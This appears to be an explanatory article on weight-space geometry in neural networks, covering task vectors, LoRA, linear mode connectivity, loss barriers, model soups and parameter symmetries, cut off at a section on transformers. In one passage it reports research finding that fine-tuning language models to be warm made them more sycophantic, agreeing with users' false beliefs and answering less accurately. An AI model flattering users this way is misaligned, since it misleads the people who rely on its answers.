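# Weight-space geometry: do directions in a neural network's parameters correspond to learned concepts?

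## What would it mean for a direction in weight space to stand for a concept?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, that training sets. For a given architecture (the number of layers, their width, and how they connect), the weights determine what the network computes. A list of n numbers is also a point in a space with n axes, so each network of that architecture is a point in weight space, or parameter space, which has one axis for every trainable parameter. A network with two weights would be a point on a plane, while Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, is a point in a space with about eight billion axes.

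Weight-space geometry is the study of how trained networks are arranged in weight space and what, if anything, the distances and directions between them mean. Subtracting one network's weights from another's gives a vector, the weight difference. The field's most ambitious hope is that some of these vectors correspond to concepts people have names for, so that moving a model's weights along one makes the model more polite and moving them the opposite way makes it ruder. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat collections of trained weights as data in their own right. Their survey covers both interpolating between models and predicting a model's behaviour from its weights. These are separate problems, and a good result on one may not resolve the other.

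### Training, fine-tuning and LoRA

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network's outputs fit the training data. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. The training procedure repeatedly works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes that change. Together, these changes move the network's point in weight space toward lower loss.

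For most language models this happens in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of general text produces a base checkpoint. Fine-tuning then trains that checkpoint further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the pretrained weights as Φ₀ and the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ. The weight difference ΔΦ is a task vector, meaning the fine-tuned weights minus the weights that fine-tuning started from. It has as many entries as the model has weights, which is 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3.

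Hu and colleagues proposed LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to avoid training and storing all of those entries. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A matrix W, with d rows and k columns, multiplies a vector of incoming values x to produce Wx. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds a trained product BA to it, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 1,000,000 numbers. At rank r = 1, B is a column of 1,000 numbers and A is a row of 1,000, so LoRA adjusts 2,000.

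The product BA is still a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, but every row is a multiple of A. For an input vector x, Ax is a single number that measures how strongly x matches the pattern A, and the update adds B, scaled by that number, to the output. A higher rank adds more such pairs of A and B. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged, so a comparison between two LoRA models should use BA rather than the two factors. Hu and colleagues applied rank-4 updates to two of the matrices in each attention layer of GPT-3, which cut the file for one fine-tuned model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Files this small make it practical to fine-tune hundreds of models from one base checkpoint, about as many as a study of how models are arranged in weight space needs.

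### Two tools for comparing directions

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they have the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposites. For two random directions in n dimensions, its typical size is about 1/√n, which is 0.001 when n is a million. Almost any two unrelated vectors are therefore nearly perpendicular, which is not true in two or three dimensions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* how this weakened some early evidence about concepts in language models. Researchers had found perpendicular vectors for unrelated concepts, but others then pointed out that random vectors would have looked much the same.

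A clearly positive cosine is more informative, but it can arise for reasons unrelated to the concepts being compared. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of one language model, each fine-tuned towards a different trait, by the average shift that fine-tuning caused in the model's activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines were positive, mainly because the vectors shared a "fine-tuned" axis that accounted for roughly half of each vector's length. Once the researchers removed this axis, traits they expected to be opposites were no more opposed than random pairs. The study measured activations, not weights, but anyone comparing weight differences from a common base checkpoint could likewise mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for a similarity between concepts.

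Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of vectors, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) applied it to the internal values of a language model as it processed sentences that gave a clock time and a weekday. The first component followed the clock time, and the second and third together followed the day. PCA only finds directions and ranks them by spread. The researchers could name these components "time" and "day" because they had written the prompts and knew what varied. If PCA were applied to the weights of a collection of fine-tuned models, the first component might correspond to politeness or to how long each model was trained.

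Both tools also depend on the coordinates. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note that cosines and PCA presuppose a way of measuring angles and lengths. They also note that if a quantity changes when someone rewrites the network without changing its function, it is a property of how the network is written rather than of the model. They make this argument about internal values, but it also applies to weights. Reordering a layer's hidden units, for example, rearranges the weights without changing the function, and such rewritings complicate any comparison between separately trained networks.

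### What a "politeness vector" might contain

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a base checkpoint on several thousand courteous replies, subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned ones, and labels the difference "politeness". Training didn't use that label. It changed the weights in whatever ways made those replies more probable. The vector therefore also encodes a tendency towards long replies if the examples were long, and towards talk of refunds and delivery dates if they came from customer-service logs. If the writers seldom contradicted the customer, it probably encodes some deference too. It probably also includes changes that any fine-tuning on dialogue would have made, and some accidental effects of the order in which the examples arrived.

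The nearest real case suggests that this worry matters in practice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote the replies in a set of real conversations to be warmer while aiming to keep their content, and fine-tuned five language models on the result. According to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the set contained 1,617 conversations and the four open models were fine-tuned with LoRA. The models became warmer, but they also gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average, and their replies shrank from 877 to 734 characters. When the user stated a false belief, warmth training added 11 points to the error rate. Three of the models were also fine-tuned on the same conversations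 in a cold style and stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues measured behaviour and did not examine directions in the weights, but the weight changes that made the models warmer also made them less accurate and more agreeable.

Another experiment shows that fine-tuning on neutral text can itself shift a model's answers. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA updates on short reactions to everyday events, each set written from one belief about the self, such as being incapable or being worthy. They then had the models choose among replies on a questionnaire. In three models they also trained control updates on emotionally neutral replies to the same events, and these controls alone raised the choice of "worthy"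 replies by 13.9 to 24.4 points. Training on "worthy" reactions raised it by a further 5.0 to 16.7 points. The total increase would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of the belief. The engineer with the politeness vector needs the same kind of control, a second model fine-tuned on neutral replies to the same prompts.

### Why directions in activations do not settle the matter

The idea that concepts are directions is already familiar from activation space. Activations are the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its output, and each input produces its own. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, describes the hypothesis as the idea that a language model represents high-level concepts as directions in this space. In its simplest form, the step from the activations for "king" to those for "queen" resembles the step from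 "man" to "woman". If the hypothesis holds for a concept, a researcher can measure the concept with a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) or change it by adding a vector to the activations (steering).

The evidence is good for some concepts and bad for others. Lee and colleagues list sentiment and the latitude and longitude of places among the successes, but conclude that the hypothesis can be judged only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset. Their best illustration is a network trained on the board game Othello, where probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. The days of the week are one outright exception. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that they lie on a circle, which no single direction can capture.

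Even if every concept matched a direction in activation space, that wouldn't show that concepts match directions in weight space. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) explain linear concepts by the way next-token training shapes a model's representations, but their argument doesn't cover how different models are arranged in weight space. Changing weights also affects a model differently from steering its activations. Steering in its simplest form adds the same vector v to the activations for every input, while a fixed weight change ΔW adds ΔW·x, which depends on the input x. If ΔW is rank-1, it adds nothing for an input with no component along the pattern A, so a rank-1 update for politeness could soften refusals and leave recipes unchanged.

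A network's output is also generally not a linear function of its weights, so the effects of weight changes need not add up or scale proportionally. The smallest two-layer network, f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, outputs x when both weights are 1. Raising either weight to 2 gives 2x, an increase of x. Raising both gives 4x, not the 3x that would result if the effects added. Half of the joint change gives 2.25x, although the midpoint between the two outputs, x and 4x, is 2.5x. Real networks have many more layers, with nonlinear steps between them.

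For small enough changes, these discrepancies become negligible. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive a first-order equivalence between fine-tuning and steering, which ignores squared and higher-order terms in the change. It requires that the steering be applied at a suitable place and be allowed to vary with the input. They also show that the two methods can express different functions. In their simplified block, which adds a computed term F(x) to its input x, a weight update can change F(x) alone, whereas steering after the addition has to change x and F(x) together. So an activation direction for politeness is a reason to look for a matching direction in the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

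### Four claims and how to test them

"Directions in weight space are meaningful" can mean at least four things. The weakest is the interpolation claim, that points on the straight line between two trained models are also working models. The test for the polite model is to build networks with weights (1 − t)·θ_base + t·θ_polite for several values of t between 0 and 1 and measure the loss of each. A loss barrier near zero supports the claim, where the barrier is the largest amount by which a measured loss exceeds the linear interpolation between the losses of the two original models.

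It supports little else. The models along the line might all write fluently while politeness appears abruptly at t = 0.6. Something similar happens in activations. When Gupta and colleagues moved a model's activations steadily around the circle of weekdays at an early layer, its behaviour changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Good lines from the base checkpoint to the polite model and to a model that summarises contracts also give no information about the point reached by adding both weight differences to the base, because that point lies on neither line.

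The composition claim is that adding weight differences adds their effects on behaviour. *WAQS* (2026) gives the usual name for this practice, task arithmetic, which means editing a model by adding or negating task vectors without further training. A test of this claim scores four models on both courtesy and contract summaries: the base checkpoint, the base plus each vector alone, and the base plus both. If the claim holds, the combined model gains about as much on each measure as the single-vector models did. This result would show that these two vectors don't interfere with each other, but not that anyone could recognise a polite model by its weights. Two polite models trained on different data might have nearly perpendicular weight differences, even if adding either one has the expected effect.

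The decoding claim is that one can predict an attribute of a model, such as politeness, from its weights. To test this, a researcher collects many fine-tuned models, some polite and some not, fits a predictor on part of the collection, and checks it on the rest, preferably on models whose training data came from different sources. If all the polite models were trained on one company's logs, a predictor could score well by detecting the effect of those logs rather than politeness.

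A direction can predict an attribute without changing it under intervention, so successful decoding is not enough to show that the direction stands for a concept. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, which works with activations, Yap (2026) reports that two traits responded differently to steering although probes had predicted them almost equally well, and warns that a direction that predicts behaviour need not cause it. Yao and colleagues give a more formal reason for caution. A probe and a displacement are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates. The best direction for reading an attribute is therefore not, in general, the direction to move in to change it.

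The concept claim is the strongest. Moving along one direction must gradually change one named attribute, across inputs and starting models, and leave other attributes alone. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a counterpart of the last condition for activations, called causal selectivity: adding any multiple of a concept's vector leaves the probabilities of other attributes unchanged. A fair test for weights would be to add the politeness vector from one set of models, at several strengths and with both signs, to models not used to find it. Human raters would score the courtesy of responses to many kinds of prompts. The researcher would also track accuracy, response length and agreement with false statements, and would repeat all the measurements with a random vector of equal length and with the vector from neutral fine-tuning.

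Researchers need to define an attribute before testing whether a direction stands for it. Lee and colleagues complain that the loosest version of the linear representation hypothesis survives any counterexample, because its defenders can reply that the failed concept was not one of those they had in mind. Similarly, if the politeness vector turns out to make models agree with false statements, its defenders can say that politeness included deference all along.

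## What does a straight low-loss path between two networks show?

Most pairs of trained networks have no straight low-loss path between them. If two people each train a good image classifier from scratch and average the weights, the resulting network will usually do little better than guessing. Some pairs do have such a path, and researchers have tried to find out which ones and what they have in common.

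### Measuring a barrier

The loss barrier between networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ is

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big)\Big]$$

The part subtracted is the loss a point on the line would have if loss changed at a steady rate from one end to the other. Suppose θ₁ has a loss of 0.20, θ₂ has 0.30, and the network halfway between them has 0.65. A steady change would give 0.25 at the midpoint, so the barrier there is 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40. These three values give only a lower bound on the barrier's height, because the peak may be elsewhere on the line. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the loss at intervals of one tenth along each line.

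Some researchers use the error rate (the share of wrong answers) instead of the loss, and subtract the average of the two ends from the highest error on the path. If error climbs steadily from 10% at one end to 20% at the other, this convention gives a barrier of 20 − 15 = 5 points, while the formula above gives zero. The two conventions agree when the networks perform equally well. The barrier also depends on the data used to measure it, so two networks may have no barrier on one dataset and a high one on another.

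### From curved paths to straight ones

The first low-loss paths that researchers found between separately trained networks were curved. In 2018, Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. independently joined pairs of image classifiers by paths along which the loss stayed almost constant. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) describes both methods. Draxler's group started with the straight line between two networks, inserted intermediate points and adjusted them until the path bent around the high-loss region. Garipov's group fitted simple curves, such as chains of straight segments.

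These results changed the picture of the loss landscape, which people had imagined as a set of isolated pits. They reveal much less about the two networks at the ends, because the search chooses the points in between for their low loss. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) draw on earlier theory to argue that, with enough spare parameters, some continuous low-loss path joins any two networks that fit the same data, even if they rely on completely different parts of the input. A straight path involves no search, because its two ends determine every point on it, so a pair of networks can fail the test of having low loss all along the line between them.

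Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, based an experiment on that test. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits them with the term *linear mode connectivity*, which means that the barrier along the straight line between two networks is near zero. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end. The copies saw the same images in different random orders and with different random alterations, such as crops. They then measured the error of 30 networks spaced evenly along the line between the finished copies. They averaged nine comparisons for each setting and counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, to allow for noise.

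With k = 0, the copies shared nothing but their random initial weights. For every network except the smallest, the error between the finished copies rose to the level of random guessing. Letting the copies share a little training first made the barrier disappear:

| Network | Training images | Earliest copying point that gave connected copies |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Initialisation |
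| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Step 1,000, or 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000, or 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | Epoch 28, or 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18, or 20% |

These figures are for error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 had to be copied later to become connected, and Inception-v3 did not become connected at any copying point that Frankle and colleagues tried.

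Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could explain their lower barriers. To check this, the researchers gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run whatever the value of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. So early training seems to determine which connected region a network ends up in, and the order of the data afterwards only determines where in that region it stops.

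Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, compare two copies of a network to hikers who lose each other in fog on the way down a mountain. If they separate near the summit, they may descend on opposite sides, but if they separate lower down, they will probably reach the same valley. To test this, the researchers copied ResNet-20 after 0, 1, 2 and 15 epochs (passes through the training data) and tracked the error along the straight path between the copies as they trained. Copies made at initialisation had a wide ridge of high error between them throughout training. Copies made after a few epochs had a lower ridge, which appeared within 10 to 20 epochs of the split and lasted to the end. Copies made much later had only a bump between them.

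Singh and colleagues also estimate the height of the barrier. If Δ is the weight difference between the two finished networks and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction, then

$$B(\alpha)\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

when H is similar at both ends. At the midpoint this equals one eighth of ΔᵀHΔ. The barrier therefore grows with the square of the distance between the networks, and it is high if the line runs in a direction in which the loss is sensitive. The formula drops all higher-order terms, so it can only be a rough guide at realistic distances. Singh and colleagues illustrate barriers with a one-weight landscape, L(θ) = (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a loss of 1 in the middle. The second derivative is 8 at both minima and the distance between them is 2, so the formula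 predicts a barrier of 4 where the real one is 1. For ResNet-20 they report that the predictions came reasonably close to the measured barriers.

Two networks that start from the same weights are not always connected by a straight low-loss path, and whether they are can depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight changes. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of digit classifiers from the same initial weights with different data orders. Some had eight layers with no nonlinear steps between them. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a moderate learning rate, the error barrier between these networks was 0.06 points. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, it was about 74 points, although all of these networks classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. Between networks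 with one nonlinear hidden layer, Adam at a high learning rate produced a barrier of 2.86 points. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training cut this to 0.23, which fits the evidence that early training matters most.

### Why fine-tuned models are usually connected

Models fine-tuned from one base checkpoint are like Frankle and colleagues' copies, if the copies were made very late in training. But fine-tuning usually introduces new data, which could push the models out of the region they started in. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* by fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained image classifiers on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They found no barrier between two models fine-tuned on the same dataset. Pairs trained from scratch on those datasets did have barriers, even when both models started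 from the same random weights.

The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together in weight space. On photographs, two fine-tuned models were 193 units apart, while two models trained from scratch were 815 apart. On chest X-rays the distances differed much less (200 and 255), so distance alone may not explain the difference in connectivity. The fine-tuned pairs also had more similar activations. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned chest X-ray models scored 0.82 in the first group of layers and 0.16 in the last, while models trained from scratch scored 0.01 and 0.04. Most of the similarity was in the early layers, where fine-tuned networks tend to reuse general visual features from pretraining.

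These distances can also be used to estimate roughly whether fine-tuning moves both models in the same direction. On photographs, a fine-tuned model was 165 units from the base checkpoint. If both models were at that distance and 193 units from each other, the cosine similarity of their task vectors was about 0.31. The same calculation gives 0.64 for chest X-rays. Both values are far above what two random directions would produce in a space with millions of dimensions. But for photographs, most of each vector was still perpendicular to the other, even though the two models learned the same task from the same data. Two models can be linearly connected without having moved in the same direction, so a low-loss line between them doesn't identify a unique direction for the task.

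Weight averaging makes practical use of this connectivity. In model soups, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one base checkpoint several times with different training settings and averaged the resulting weights. According to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the average performed better. A soup is a single network, so running it takes no more computation than running one of the fine-tuned models, whereas an ensemble, the usual way to combine models, runs every model on each input and averages their outputs.

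Flat lines between pairs of models are not enough for a soup of three or more, because the average of three models is inside the triangle they form, not on its sides. Juneja and colleagues found that the loss rose in the middle of some triangles of language models, even though all three models came from one well-connected group. They also report that Wortsman and colleagues had less success with soups for text than for images, and suggest that some of the averages were on a loss barrier.

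### When averaging weights averages features

If the loss stays low all along the line, the networks on it must be doing something sensible inside. Zhou and colleagues looked at what that is. They took pairs of linearly connected image classifiers and compared two things at each layer: the activations (or features) of the network with interpolated weights, and the interpolation of the two original networks' features. In symbols, they tested whether

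$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)\;\propto\;\alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B)$$

where f^(ℓ) stands for the features at layer ℓ and the sign ∝ allows a difference in overall scale. They call this property layerwise linear feature connectivity. On three image datasets and several architectures, the two sides pointed in almost the same direction at nearly every layer. The original networks' features differed clearly from each other, so the match was not a trivial result of comparing two near-identical networks. Pairs with a barrier between them did not show the property.

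This is surprising because a network is not a linear function of its weights, as the two-weight example f(x) = w₂·w₁·x illustrated. Zhou and colleagues trace it to two conditions, which are easiest to follow at the midpoint of the line. A layer multiplies the incoming features H by its weights W. If the incoming features are already the average of the two networks' features, the averaged layer computes

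$$\tfrac{1}{2}(W_A+W_B)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(H_A+H_B)=\tfrac{1}{4}\big(W_AH_A+W_BH_B+W_AH_B+W_BH_A\big)$$

The last two products are mixed terms, in which one network's weights multiply the other's features. The first condition is that the mixed terms have the same sum as the unmixed ones. The expression then reduces to ½(W_A·H_A + W_B·H_B), the average of what the two layers compute separately. Rearranging the condition gives (W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B) = 0, so multiplying the difference between the networks' features by the difference between their weights produces zero.

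The second condition concerns the nonlinear step, which in these networks is a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a hidden unit receives 3 in one network and 1 in the other, the ReLU changes neither number, and averaging before or after it gives 2. If the unit receives 3 and −1, averaging first gives 1, while applying the ReLU first gives 1.5. The order therefore makes little difference only if corresponding units are mostly on or off for the same inputs. Zhou and colleagues found that both conditions held closely in connected pairs, and proved that together they imply the layerwise property.

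The property explains the low error on the line. If both original networks give their highest score to the right answer, so does any weighted average of their outputs. The interpolated network can therefore err only where at least one of the originals does, so if each original errs on at most 5% of inputs, every network on the line between them errs on at most 10%. The property also suggests why soups work, since a soup behaves roughly like an ensemble of the networks averaged to make it.

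The two networks may still compute in different ways. The layerwise property means that their features blend smoothly, but two sets of features can do this while responding to different things in the image. A network halfway between a model that relies on shape and one that relies on texture might use some of each.

The equation could also hold for two models fine-tuned from one base checkpoint on different tasks, such as recognising cars and reading digits. If it did, their average would contain a weakened version of both models' features at every layer, which would help explain why adding task vectors can combine skills. Zhou and colleagues' results do not establish this, because the image classifiers in each of their pairs had learned the same task. Different tasks also make both conditions harder to meet, because one task may require a hidden unit to be on for an input where the other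 requires it to be off.

### Text classifiers that fall into separate groups

Juneja and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are not always connected by a straight low-loss path, and that the barriers between them can coincide with a difference in behaviour. They studied 100 classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, a pretrained language model, on the standard MNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". The models differed only in the order of their training examples and the random starting weights of their final layer.

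A classifier can do well on this task by answering "follows" whenever the two sentences contain the same words. To detect this shortcut, the researchers used a diagnostic set of pairs that share their words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Models that scored well on it were well connected to each other, and so were models that scored badly, but there were barriers between the two groups. Being well connected is therefore not a sign of quality.

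Juneja and colleagues grouped the models using the convexity gap, a stricter measure than barrier height. It is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. If the losses at five points along the line are 0.5, 0.2, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.5, the barrier over the whole line is zero because no loss exceeds those at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.25, because the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.45 between the two dips. They computed the gap from ordinary MNLI examples and did not use the diagnostic set to group the models.

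The grouping nevertheless predicted the diagnostic scores. The two groups had similar average accuracy on ordinary examples, 84.4% for the larger group and 83.9% for the smaller group of 12 models, but on the diagnostic set the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller 9.6%. Models from the smaller group tended to do better on another diagnostic set, which tests whether shared phrases mislead models. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger group as sensitive to syntax, with shortcuts of its own, and the smaller group as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

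This is the best evidence in the connectivity literature that position in weight space can reflect a strategy a person could name, but it has limits. Even the better group averaged only 30% on the diagnostic set, where a coin toss would score 50%. In a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the models again formed two groups, but their average diagnostic scores were close (0.436 and 0.424), and performance on ordinary examples predicted the grouping better than the diagnostic did. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one model out of 48 stood apart from the rest. Plain distance in weight space also predicted the diagnostic scores well, so barriers may add no information beyond distance.

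The groups also depended on the pretraining and the fine-tuning method. Models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups. With BERT, the groups largely disappeared when the researchers trained the new final layer first and then the rest of the network. Training that layer alone has a single best solution, so all the models began the second stage with nearly the same weights.

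### Image models with a planted shortcut

Juneja and colleagues had to identify their models' strategies after training, whereas Lubana and colleagues built the possible strategies into the data. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images and used its position to indicate the correct label, so a network could classify a photograph of a plane from either the plane or the box. Networks tend to learn the easier rule, and those trained on these images relied heavily on the box.

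Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected, so a model that ignores the box differs in mechanism from one that needs it. "Mechanism" here means what a model responds to, and two networks could have the same mechanism but compute their answers through quite different internal steps. When the researchers compared a model that used the box with one trained on images without it, they found curved low-loss paths between the two but no straight ones, even after reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other.

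To test whether fine-tuning could remove the shortcut, they took models trained on images with the box and trained them further on clean images. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned model stayed linearly connected to the original and still used the box. With a large learning rate, there was a barrier between the two models, and the fine-tuned model no longer used the box. When every original training image had carried an informative box, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and changed which features the model used. Those models had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so fine-tuning had no useful features to build on.

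On the strength of this pattern, Lubana and colleagues designed a method that creates a barrier on purpose. Connectivity-based fine-tuning rewards the model for high loss at points between itself and the original, up to a limit. A second term pulls together the model's average activations for images of the same class with and without the box. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning used models whose original training set had the box on 60% of its images and 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

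| Method | No box | Informative box | Box in random position | Informative box on a random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

On clean images, the two models appear to perform equally well. The other columns show that ordinary fine-tuning left the shortcut in place. Moving the box misled the model, and it followed the box even when the picture showed something else. The new method reduced how often this second error happened to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. When 90% of the original training images carried the cue, the model still followed it on 46% of random images.

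This success is only indirect evidence about barriers, because the method combines two terms and Lubana and colleagues found that both were necessary. The barrier term pushes the model away from its old solution, and the second term specifies which cue the model should stop using.

### What follows from a barrier, and from its absence

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks are not linearly connected, they must differ in mechanism. They prove this only for a simple case with one hidden layer and support it elsewhere with experiments. The conjecture exempts parameter symmetries, and the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x shows why. The output is x when both weights are 1 and when both are −1. At the midpoint both weights are 0, so the output is always 0. The straight line therefore has a barrier even though the two networks compute the same function.

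The exemption makes the conjecture hard to test. Before attributing a barrier to a difference in mechanism, a researcher has to rule out every rewriting of one network that would remove the barrier, and a large network has too many rewritings to check. Juneja and colleagues tried to match up the units of their BERT models and found them already aligned, but they accept that a better match may exist. The eight-layer networks trained with Adam have no nonlinear steps, so each can only compute a weighted sum of pixels for every digit, which leaves little room for different strategies. The barriers of about 74 points between them more likely reflect the many ways of spreading one such computation over eight layers. A barrier is therefore a good reason to look for a difference in behaviour, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

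The opposite inference, from a flat line to a shared mechanism, is even weaker, and Lubana and colleagues do not make it. They note that any two exact solutions of a linear system can be interpolated, whatever each one relies on. For example, suppose a model with two inputs, shape s and background b, outputs w₁·s + w₂·b. If s and b are always equal in the training data and the right answer is s, then the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly. So does every point between them, since w₁ and w₂ still add up to 1. The barrier is zero, even though the first model uses only shape and the second uses only background. The second model will fail on pictures with mismatched backgrounds.

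In real networks, too, behaviour can change along a line without a barrier. When Juneja and colleagues interpolated between two models that both relied on shared words, loss on the diagnostic set fell well below its value at either end, so the networks in between depended less on this shortcut than the two trained models did. Along the curved paths between their good and bad models, however, loss on the diagnostic set rose to a peak while loss on ordinary examples stayed nearly constant. A model's politeness could likewise change abruptly along a straight line without a barrier, because politeness hardly affects the loss on ordinary text.

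### Connectivity beyond classifiers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Yao, Zhang and Tian instead studied a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions. They trained two models of each kind from different random starts and searched for a curved path between them. To find it, they moved a few layers of one model a short distance towards the other, retrained until the loss was low again, and repeated this thousands of times. The search took 59 hours for the diffusion model and 77 for NanoCLIP.

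For NanoCLIP, the training loss never exceeded 0.09 along the new path, and training accuracy never fell below 95%. On the same pair, the loss with Draxler's older method peaked at 6.69 and accuracy fell to 5%. For the diffusion model, the new path kept the training loss to about 0.03, but the loss on unseen images reached 0.15, not much better than the older method's 0.18.

The study extends curved connectivity to one pair of each kind of model, but it does not extend linear connectivity, because Yao, Zhang and Tian deliberately used models that shared no early training and did not align their units. Near the end of the diffusion path, already close to the target model, they tried a straight line for the remaining distance. The training loss rose to 0.038, slightly above the 0.034 of the path up to that point. They also generated 1,000 pictures from each of 41 models along the path. Pictures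 from the middle were generally worse than those from the ends by a standard measure of image quality, although the training loss had barely changed.

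## Do weights mean the same thing in separately trained networks?

Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, which computes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$$

The two units have input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1). When the input x is positive, only the first unit is on, and it passes x through. When x is negative, only the second unit is on, and its output weight of −1 turns the −x it produces back into x.

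Swapping the hidden units gives input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1). This network adds the same two terms in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. In weight space, the first network is the point (1, −1, 1, −1) and the second is (−1, 1, −1, 1). The difference between them is (−2, 2, −2, 2), which has length 4. Adding all of this difference to the first network's weights leaves its function unchanged, but adding half of it makes every weight 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is −1, so a researcher who compared them as vectors would think the networks were opposites.

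A change of the weights that leaves the function alone is a parameter symmetry, and this one is a permutation, or reordering, of hidden units. In a larger network, a permutation matrix P reorders the rows of one layer's weights, and the next layer's columns follow suit:

$$W'_{\ell}=PW_{\ell},\qquad W'_{\ell+1}=W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

Random initial weights don't favour any particular order of the units in a layer, so two training runs that learn the same features will generally put them in different units. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50.

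ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. Doubling a unit's input weights doubles its activation, and halving its output weights cancels the effect. The same works for any positive factor, so each network belongs to a continuous family of equivalent ones.

### The symmetries of a transformer

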